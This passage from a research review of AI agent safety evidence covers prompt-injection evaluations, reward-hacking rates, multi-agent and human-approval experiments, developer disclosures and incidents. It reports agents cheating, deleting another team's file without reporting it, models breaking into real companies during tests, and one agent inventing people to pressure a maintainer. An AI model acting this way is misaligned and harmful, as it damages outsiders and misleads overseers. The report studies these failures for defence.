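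Bengio and colleagues cite no article of the EU AI Act under the other three principles, which are least privilege, resilience to attack and multi-agent stability. This partly reflects which articles they chose to cite, since Article 15 requires cybersecurity for high-risk systems. As a result, least privilege, one of their clearest areas of consensus, is supported by advice from five official sources but by no law. They acknowledge that it is "not yet an enforceable regulation".

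The number of sources on a topic can mislead readers about how much practical guidance they contain. The report cites four current official documents on multi-agent stability, nearly as many as on least privilege, but one is a request for information and another is a research report. The cited passages on multi-agent stability mostly name dangers, such as cascading failures and deadlock, while the sources on least privilege give instructions, such as denying agents administrator privileges.

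*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) supports the view that there is little work on multi-agent systems. Chu sorted 116 papers into a grid of seven layers of an agent system and four timescales of attack. Six of the 28 cells combine the top three layers (coordination among agents, the wider ecosystem and governance) with the slowest attacks, such as those that build up over many sessions. These six cells held only 9 of 144 placements, or 6.3 per cent. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested attacks on those timescales. The exact counts are uncertain because Chu did the sorting alone and excluded most vendor reports and conference talks. However, Chu relaxed the inclusion criteria for 26 recent papers because they addressed neglected areas, which should have made the gap look smaller.

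Frameworks can also agree on a principle but leave the hardest decisions open. Galdon Clavell and colleagues identify seven frameworks that recognise the leakage of personal information as a risk, then work through published test results for GPT-4-0314, a 2023 model. The model revealed email addresses in 0 per cent of trials when its prompt contained no example of such a leak, 51 per cent after one example and 84 per cent after three. The company Eticas gave the model its worst grade, but had to choose the thresholds itself. A comparison could therefore report convergence because all seven frameworks recognise the risk, or a gap because they set no common limit on the leakage rate.

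### A missing word and a missing duty

Zhang and colleagues give no source or search method for their claim about missing references, and the claim is wrong as written. The EU AI Act defines an AI system as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", and NIST's framework uses the same phrase. The Act's criteria for systemic risk also include a model's autonomy and access to tools.

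The claim is also wrong for frontier safety policies. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lists "long-range autonomy" as a subject for research, and Google DeepMind's covers models that resist human control. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their recommendations on agents in February 2026, a month before the date Zhang and colleagues give for their governance survey. The claim may hold for ISO/IEC 42001, where Eticas found no match for its agentic risks, although matching risks is different from searching for a word.

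The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents, so a narrower claim would be correct. But whether a document names agents does not determine whether it imposes duties on them. The Act's duties will apply to an agent that ranks job applicants, while Singapore's framework is about agents and imposes no duties. Adding the word "agent" to the Act would not bring the manufacturer's payments agent into the high-risk category.

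The European Commission's preliminary view is that general AI frameworks such as the EU AI Act already cover agents. A law written in general terms does not need rewriting each time developers change their products. Critics such as Nannini and colleagues accept that the Act applies to high-risk agents but doubt that an agent could comply if its behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues list three options for regulators: amend existing frameworks, issue guidance on how to interpret them, or write new ones for agents. Guidance may be enough where a duty exists and companies don't know how to apply it, but it can't create a duty for an agent outside the high-risk category. That would take an amendment or a new law.

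Zhang and colleagues make a stronger argument about duties that nobody clearly holds. The tool protocol MCP launched in November 2024 without authentication. Its developers could fix that themselves, so MCP had authentication within four months. But no institution is clearly responsible for auditing tool descriptions, certifying the servers that offer tools or governing the registries that list them. Even if every framework in these comparisons had used the word "agent", the misleading tool description in the furniture retailer's case might still have gone unchecked.

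## Experiments on whether the recommended safeguards work

Most experiments on agent safety measure how often agents fail. Far fewer compare the same agent with and without a recommended safeguard, although a company would want that comparison before relying on the safeguard. Researchers have collected millions of attacks on agents, but the two main experiments on human approval had only 80 and 113 participants.

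### New attacks on a resistant agent

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested whether an agent that resists known attacks also resists new ones. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes one agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, Slack and banking. In each scenario, the agent had a legitimate task but came across data containing a prompt injection. The attack succeeded if the agent completed the attacker's task.

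The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time in the workspace. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then wrote new attacks against this model, using some of the workspace tasks, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings without adaptation.

This result supports the advice to keep red-teaming an agent instead of rerunning a fixed set of attacks. It covers one model from 2024, so the 81 per cent figure is weak evidence about current agents. But a vendor that reported only the 11 per cent figure would have told customers how the agent handled old attacks, and very little about what a determined attacker could do.

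CAISI also tried five malicious tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57 per cent on a single attempt to 80 per cent after repeated attempts. If every attempt had had an independent 57 per cent chance, nearly all the attacks would have succeeded, so some must have been blocked more consistently than others. The average also combined very different harms. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger, while another was to download and run a malicious program, which often succeeded and could enable further attacks.

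### Two public competitions

Gray Swan, an AI security company, has run much larger tests with UK AISI and several AI developers, paying members of the public to attack anonymised models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes the first of the two competitions below, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the second.

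| | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | About 3.2% |

The two competitions differed too much for the similar rates in the last row to show that agents stayed equally vulnerable. The second was harder for attackers in one respect, because in nearly every scenario an attack succeeded only if the agent also hid it from the user in its final reply. The second also covered only indirect attacks, which arrive in material the agent reads, while the first included direct attacks, in which the attacker talks to the agent.

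In the first competition, indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions, compared with 5.7 per cent for direct attacks. These rates are higher than the one in the table because a session can contain several attempts. For forbidden actions, such as an illicit payment, the rates were 36.8 per cent for indirect attacks and 4.2 per cent for direct ones. Participants chose their own methods, so this was not a controlled comparison, but the result fits the advice to limit what untrusted material can cause an agent to do.

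Attackers eventually broke every model in both competitions. In the second, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both teams found that a model's general capability was a poor predictor of its resistance to attack.

Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, particularly models from the same developer. This weakens the case for the Five Eyes agencies' suggestion to have several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, since the same attack may work on more than one of them.

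Models released in 2026 still differ widely in how often attacks on them succeed. In a competition that tested 24 models and ended on 27 November, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Gray Swan's competitions include attempts to obtain forbidden content as well as prompt injections, so these figures do not measure hijacking alone.

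### From a laboratory rate to daily use

A success rate per attempt is the chance that an attempted attack works. To estimate how often a deployed agent will be hijacked, a company also needs to know how many attacks reach the agent and how many of the successful ones its other controls would stop.

Suppose the manufacturer's payments agent reads 2,000 documents a day and one in 10,000 (an invented rate) contains an attack. The agent would receive 73 attacks a year. If 0.5 per cent of attacks succeed, the manufacturer should expect one successful attack in a little under three years. If 8.5 per cent succeed, it should expect about six a year. If the agent cannot change bank details, most of the six might achieve nothing.

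The competition rates are probably too high for this purpose, because participants could read the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would usually have to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks of this kind, and say the results do not measure how often attacks happen in the real world.

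But the average also includes many failed attempts by people who were still experimenting. A criminal can experiment elsewhere and send only the version that works, possibly to hundreds of companies on the same day. Some attack strategies in the second competition worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. A company that expects one successful attack every three years could therefore have none for five years and then several in a week.

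### Unsafe behaviour without a hijacking

Agents also do harmful things when nobody has planted an instruction. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested agents built on seven models on 356 tasks. The agents used real software in sealed environments and dealt with simulated colleagues. In some tasks, the user or a colleague had bad intentions. Others had a harmless goal but offered an easy, unsafe way to reach it.

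Claude Sonnet 4 behaved unsafely in 49 per cent of the tasks in which it got far enough to face the danger, and o3-mini did so in 73 per cent. Agents did not get that far in 35 to 49 per cent of tasks, depending on the model. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are more outdated than the method.

Those percentages come from another AI model, which read each run and judged it. The researchers also wrote a program for each task to check whether harm had actually happened, such as a leaked file. By that measure, o3-mini was unsafe in only 32 per cent of tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 was still unsafe in 49 per cent, which reverses their order. One likely reason is that the judge also counted failed attempts at unsafe actions, and weaker agents fail at harmful tasks as well as useful ones. The judge missed some harm that the programs caught, especially in tasks with passwords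 and other credentials. IMDA's advice to combine fixed rules with a model's judgement looks sound on this evidence.

Gray Swan's tracker covers newer models and a narrower problem, "reward hacking", in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. It gives results for 20 models on 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

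| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, which supports GovTech's rule that organisations compare several models before deployment. Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent, so organisations need to compare individual models rather than developers. The scenarios give agents an opportunity to cheat that much routine work may lack, so the manufacturer should not expect 0.8 per cent of its payments to involve cheating. It could still reasonably treat a model near the bottom of the table as unfit for unsupervised work.

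Cheating can also be hard to detect. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2026), UK AISI used an AI monitor to look for agents that broke the rules of a test or went outside its scope. It improved the monitor several times and checked it against examples that people had found, but still describes the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Companies that follow the common advice to monitor agents automatically will probably have the same problem.

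### Teams of agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few experiments that add safeguards one at a time. For each of five Claude models, it compares single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on that model, with about 30 runs of each arrangement.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 per cent meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if the program discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

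Teams of agents generally chose less safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the team's detection rate for sepsis was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, which meant about 16 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. But in a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent or from tests of the same team on another task.

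| Safeguard | Result in the two programming tasks |
|---|---|
| Agents review one another's work | Unreliable, whether colleagues, dedicated reviewers or the manager did it, and even when told to focus on safety |
| Group chat | Some improvement for two models on the sepsis task, otherwise unreliable |
| One agent named as safety lead, with power to change any file | Often effective, but uneven across models |
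| Written safety specification from the manager | Modest and inconsistent improvement |
| Safety lead and specification together | The most reliable, though one model's team remained 8 points behind on the news task |

The records of the sepsis runs suggest why review failed. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they found a problem they were more likely to ignore it or leave it to somebody else. Differences in whether any agent tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the average gap between single agents and teams. Naming a lead changed these behaviours, while the specification seems to have helped by making the agents more cautious without changing them. The explanation was weaker on the news task, where these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

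The practical advice takes little effort to follow. It is to make one agent responsible for the whole result, give that agent the power to fix problems, and write down what "safe" means. The experiment covers only Claude models, and two of the researchers work at Anthropic, so other researchers need to repeat it with other models. It also treats a single agent's choice as the right one, although another organisation might balance safety and cost differently.

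Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports a further problem for agents that check one another. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 34 per cent after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. The cheating also carried over to a different problem with an empty record, where 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

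In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour also cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Vaid concludes that detecting cheating is not enough once other agents have seen it. An obvious precaution would be to move rejected work out of anything the agents share and into a log that only people can read.

### People who approve agents' actions

Experiments on human approval of agents' actions are few, small and recent. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), the first of the two main ones, tested what an approval request should show. Eighty unpaid volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. In one scenario, the user had told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asked to send the auditor a file with an ordinary name, which it had built from the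 raw invoices.

The researchers gave each group of 20 people a different request screen.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
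| The same facts, arranged to show the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The second row supports Microsoft's advice to build the request from the underlying tool call. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it better may also have helped, but the range of plausible effects for that step includes zero, and the researchers did not preregister their analysis. The resulting request took about twice as long to read as the plain one, which makes it hard to use for hundreds of actions a day.

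In the second experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of supervising an assistant. In a simulated day, 113 people who did not work in software supervised the assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

| | Person approves every action | AI model decides what to refer | Person sets rules in advance |
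|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when asked about them | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The rules did worst because people rarely used them to decide anything. People could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved most of the assistant's requests. Yet they felt about as much in control as the other groups did. This suggests that a company should not rely on user-set limits as its main protection.

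The middle column is relevant to the advice to send reviewers fewer, riskier requests. The AI model referred all seven unrequested actions and only three others, so its selection was close to ideal. People still approved the unrequested actions 46 per cent of the time. In the earlier invented example, a fresh reviewer with few requests noticed 90 per cent of harmful actions. That figure now looks optimistic for ordinary users.

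Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes. When asked about every action, 88 per cent of people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. Excluding that action lowers the approval rate in the first column from 40 to 32 per cent. The comparison with rules is also not fully random, because Yan assigned later recruits only to the rules group.

Neither experiment provides much evidence about approval fatigue, because participants saw at most 18 requests. In the first experiment, half of the requests were also unsafe, whereas a clerk might see one unsafe request a month. The small number of requests and the high share of unsafe ones probably make the participants look more careful than real reviewers.

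Some evidence from real use suggests the same. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they cannot show how often automatic approval causes harm.

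Hossain and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an interface helped people find errors in an agent's records faster but also increased their false confidence.

### Blocking an action without asking anyone

Hossain and colleagues also tested the software behind their request screen, which traces where the contents of each file came from, much like IMDA's "taint tracing". It detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations. When the researchers let it block actions automatically, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent, with a small loss of legitimate work.

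This result is the most direct support here for IMDA's preference for limits that the system enforces, but it comes from one agent and a test written by the software's own designers. Dziemian and colleagues note that newer attacks can easily bypass defences previously reported to have an attack success rate of zero, so the next step would be to let outsiders who know how the software works attack it. The software also depends on somebody stating the rule correctly. If the user had forgotten to say "summary totals only", the software would have had nothing to enforce.

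### Which advice has support

| Recommendation | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Red-team with new attacks and repeat them | Strong support for testing this way, from CAISI's work on one model and two large competitions |
| Compare models before choosing one | Good support, because rates differ widely between models |
| Give one agent responsibility for safety, with a written specification | Good support, for Claude models only |
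| Show reviewers the exact action and its background | Promising, from one small experiment |
| Block forbidden flows of data automatically | Promising, from a test of one agent |
| Have agents check one another | Tested and weak |
| Rely on ordinary users' approval, or on rules they set | Tested and weak as a main defence |
| Least privilege, sandboxes, agent identities, logs, stop mechanisms, undo and graduated autonomy | Not tested separately in any of these experiments |

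The last row contains much of the advice the frameworks agree on most. Other researchers may have tested some of these measures. A few, such as removing an agent's power to change bank details, hardly need an experiment to show that they can work, but an experiment could measure how often companies set such limits correctly and how much useful work they lose by doing so.

The case for graduated autonomy is less clear. Vaid found that agents that rarely cheat when working alone do so most of the time after seeing a teammate cheat. An agent given more autonomy because it behaved well alone might need to be tested again before it gets the same autonomy in a team.

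Slow attacks are another gap in the safeguards. Chu's survey cites a test in which attackers used only ordinary queries to plant false entries in agents' memories, with 98.2 per cent success. Of the survey's 28 combinations of system layer and timescale, seven had no published defence, and researchers had documented attacks in three of them.

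## How agents are supervised and documented in practice

Most agent developers publish little about how they test or contain their products, and people who use coding agents automatically approve more actions as they gain experience. Much of this evidence predates the official guidance of 2026, so it mainly describes the habits that the guidance would have to change. Two surveys do cover the second half of 2026.

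### What developers disclose about 30 agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) records public information about 30 prominent agents, chosen from 95 candidates found partly with AI research tools. To qualify, an agent had to work with little oversight, break a broad goal into steps, change things in its environment and handle loosely specified tasks. It also had to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without programming skills. It needed either a large public following or an important developer, such as one worth at least $1 billion.

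The final list has 12 chat products (such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code), five browser agents (such as Perplexity's Comet) and 13 business platforms where customers build their own agents (such as Microsoft Copilot Studio). For each agent, the researchers filled in 45 fields about the product, the company, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with websites and other systems, and safety. A second researcher checked every entry. Developers had four weeks to send corrections, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

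Eight of the fields concern safety, which makes 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of them.

| Safeguard or test | Result for the 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Safety tests of the agent itself | Published for 4 |
| Internal safety results | 25 have none published |
| Outside testing | Documented for 3, no information for 23 |
| Sandbox or similar isolation | Documented for 9 |
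| Pause or stop control | Documented for 20 |
| Detailed record of actions that users can see | Available for 10 |

The four agents in the first row are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the 30 agents operate at the highest levels of autonomy, and nine of those 13 have no published safety tests of this kind.

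The count of four may be too high. The evidence for Claude Code is a section on agent misuse in the system card (a developer's report on tests and risks) for the model Claude Opus 4.5, not for the agent itself. Elsewhere in the same paper, Staufer and colleagues count only two products with a dedicated system card for the agent. Customers may also learn little from a mention of outside testing. HubSpot reports that a security firm tried to break into its Breeze agents, but publishes neither the method nor the results.

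Of the 30 agents, four that can act autonomously had no documented way to stop them, and with five, users could not easily step in until the agent had finished. Some business platforms only let a customer stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. A manufacturer using such a platform might have to shut down its customer-service agent to stop a suspicious payment by another agent.

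Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, so a missing entry means only that they found no public information. A developer may run its agent in a good sandbox without describing it, and a documented stop button may fail to end background jobs. The Index also leaves out specialised agents and those that companies use only internally. It describes the market on 31 December 2025, three weeks before Singapore launched its framework, so it cannot show whether developers followed that framework. It shows what a buyer could have checked, which matters because buyers can't easily rely on undocumented safeguards.

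### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses Claude Code sessions and a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models, all from late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic can follow the Claude Code sessions from start to finish but can analyse the customers' tool calls only one at a time. Claude classified the data because privacy rules prevented staff from reading it all.

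By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. They can also interrupt the agent during a "turn", the period between when it starts working and when it stops.

| | Newer users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20%, for users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40%, for users with about 750 sessions |
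| Turns that the user interrupts | 5%, for users with about 10 sessions | About 9% |

Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest have grown. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

Claude Code also stops to ask questions. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped more often than users interrupted it. In 35 per cent of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11 per cent it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. These figures suggest that the agent responds to difficulty, but they do not include the times it carried on when it should have asked.

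### Better supervision or less of it?

Anthropic interprets the rise in both automatic approvals and interruptions as a change in how users supervise agents. New users check each action beforehand, while experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. The company concludes that regulators should not require a human to approve every action. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, because an agent that needs fewer approvals is more useful to its customers.

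This interpretation has some merit, since users must be paying attention to interrupt, and those who had stopped caring would presumably do it less. But users interrupt for many reasons. Anthropic found that 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, and 17 per cent came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who already had the help they needed. If experienced users, who interrupt in 9 per cent of turns, have the same mix of reasons, they interrupt to add context or correct the agent in only about 3 per cent of turns (0.09 × 0.32 ≈ 0.029). Anthropic's incomplete list of common reasons does not include stopping a dangerous action.

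The comparison between new and experienced users has another weakness. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more relaxed about approvals from the start. They may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

Two surveys of software workers help distinguish watching an agent's work from checking its individual actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September. Developers most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65 per cent), chosen a poor approach (54 per cent) or changed more than they had requested (51 per cent). Only 34 per cent stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

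Many of the same developers paid less attention to approvals. Wu and colleagues found that 64 per cent often approved at least one kind of action, such as giving the agent access to the internet or to sensitive files, without looking closely. The figure was nearly as high, at 61 per cent, among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they did not compensate with more safeguards.

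Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the others. Heavier users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions, but a difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems were also less careful than other developers about six of the seven kinds of action in the survey. These results are discouraging for companies that plan to rely on warnings and training, although the survey cannot show what caused the differences.

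For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. While 69 per cent said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, only 48 per cent said they read permission requests carefully. A third said they had become less careful over time, which fits the warnings about approval fatigue. But 77 per cent looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 62 per cent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

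Volunteers in both surveys described their own behaviour and may have overstated how careful they are. Still, together with Anthropic's data, the surveys suggest that experienced users keep supervising the work but scrutinise individual actions less. That may be acceptable when the agent works in a sandbox and somebody can restore every file. It would be a poor way to supervise the manufacturer's payments agent, because interrupting the agent would not bring back money it had already sent to a fraudster. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to test and review, so the pattern may not carry over to other fields.

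### How risky the agents' work is

In Anthropic's sample of customers' agents, 80 per cent of tool calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent. Only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. Most of the work was low-risk, roughly as the Five Eyes agencies later recommended. These figures are averages across all customers, so they are weak evidence about any one customer.

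Humans were involved in 67 per cent of calls on highly complex tasks, compared with 87 per cent on the simplest. Companies told NIST that oversight should increase with an agent's autonomy and the stakes. Complexity is not the same as high stakes, but a company would not want people to stop overseeing an agent simply because its task had too many steps to follow.

These percentages could be wrong in either direction. Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates as upper bounds. But Anthropic also cannot see whether a customer reviews an agent's work later, outside the data it receives. Some of the riskiest calls were probably security tests rather than real work.

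For *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 public tools for agents, published between November 2024 and February 2026 through the tool protocol MCP. Some tools only read data or help with analysis, while "action" tools change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Using download counts for a subset of the tools, Stein estimated that action tools grew from 27 to 65 per cent of use over those 16 months.

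Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer, which conflicts with the advice to give each agent a few narrow tools. Most action tools supported medium-stakes work, but Stein also found fast growth in tools for financial transactions. The stakes ratings reflect how consequential decisions are in the occupation a tool supports, so a harmless action in a high-stakes job can look riskier than it is. Downloads also do not show whether an agent called a tool, or what restrictions a company placed on it.

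### Two cases from Singapore's framework

Company case studies can describe controls that outside researchers cannot see. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files and list folders without approval, but needs approval to edit files, run commands or make network requests. A newly connected MCP server must also pass a trust check. Users or their organisations can relax these defaults for low-risk projects, but according to IMDA, projects with access to passwords or customer data need stricter settings.

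These defaults follow the advice to match approval to risk. Letting the agent read files without approval carries some risk, because a file can contain a password or a hidden instruction, but sending data out over the network would normally require approval. How well the defaults work depends on how people change them. Claude Code also starts with manual approval, but its most experienced users switch to automatic approval in over 40 per cent of sessions. IMDA recommends that organisations track rejected requests, but it gives no figures for how often engineers reject them in CodeBuddy or how many CodeBuddy projects use looser settings.

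GovTech's phased rollout of coding assistants offers more evidence of what happened in use. It began with the agency's own staff and no MCP servers. The agency found some of its safeguards too cumbersome. To use approved MCP servers, programmers at first had to set up complicated closed environments on their own machines. GovTech replaced these, where it could, with sandboxes built into the coding tools and a gateway run by the internet company Cloudflare. It also dealt with faults in its network settings before extending the assistants to other agencies. In the second phase, developers get access to the design tool Figma first and to other services later, according to demand and risk.

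The small first phase let GovTech fix these problems before thousands more people depended on the system. But IMDA does not report the number of incidents or the results of the red-team tests, so readers cannot tell whether the simpler arrangement is as safe as the one it replaced.

Organisations volunteer these cases. IMDA invites them to submit "practical examples of responsible deployment" and credits the contributors, so a company whose agent has deleted a customer database has little reason to come forward. GovTech also helped to develop the framework. Both cases, like that of Dayos and its IT tickets, describe the organisation's plans more fully than the results. They can give other companies ideas for controls but are not evidence of how common those controls are.

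### How many organisations have controls

In the largest survey of organisations, Deloitte questioned 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries for its 2026 report on AI in companies. Only 21 per cent said their organisation had a mature governance model for agents, while 74 per cent expected to use agents at least moderately by 2027. Deloitte has an interest in this result because it sells advice on closing the gap. The leaders also rated their own organisations, and a "mature" model could mean anything from a written policy to tested controls.

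*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) is an academic study based on 20 interviews and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had deployed agents. It found that teams made agents reliable mainly through the design of the whole system, not through better algorithms. Anthropic summarises the study as showing that deployed agents tend to be simple and supervised by humans. This is reassuring about 2025, but agents have since become more capable, so the study may already be out of date.

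Wu and colleagues provide the most specific recent figures, though they asked individual developers and not organisations.

| Control | Developers who reported using it |
|---|---|
| Approval or warnings before risky actions | 63% |
| Limits on what the agent can access | 53% |
| Extra human review of high-risk changes | 50% |
| Logging or auditing of the agent's actions | 20% |

The researchers recruited participants through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform. They kept only 203 of 583 submissions, mostly because many people had finished suspiciously fast. The percentages therefore cannot be generalized to all developers, let alone to banks or hospitals that use other kinds of agents.

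The low figure for logging is still surprising, because Bengio and colleagues found that audit logs were among the practices frameworks agreed on most. Some employers may keep logs centrally without their developers knowing, and some coding agents save a record by default. But these logs help only if someone knows they exist and can find them after something goes wrong.

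## Incidents and what the guidance said about them

In the best-documented agent incidents of 2026, the agents harmed or endangered outsiders while pursuing their assigned tasks, and nobody had hijacked the agents. Published guidance already recommended many of the missing safeguards, but some of the advice was too vague to help, and much of it did not fit the laboratory tests in which most of these incidents took place.

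### Four break-ins by Claude models

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Each model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, in an environment built by the testing company Irregular. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left internet access on.

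| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published booby-trapped software in a public library, then used login details leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
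| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually realised that the target was real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet studied in the same depth |

Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the software would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was fake, partly because the systems it encountered showed a date in 2026. The research model may have stopped by chance, because it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran the case from various points.

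### Similar cases at other organisations

Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* quotes Meta's statement that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave one of Meta's models internet access. The model then used a security flaw to enter another company's systems. Willison notes that Google confirmed its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular. OpenAI's agent instead reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

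The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July, for which the institute had deliberately left internet access open. Ten of the runs included unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour.

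### Two harmless requests that led to break-ins

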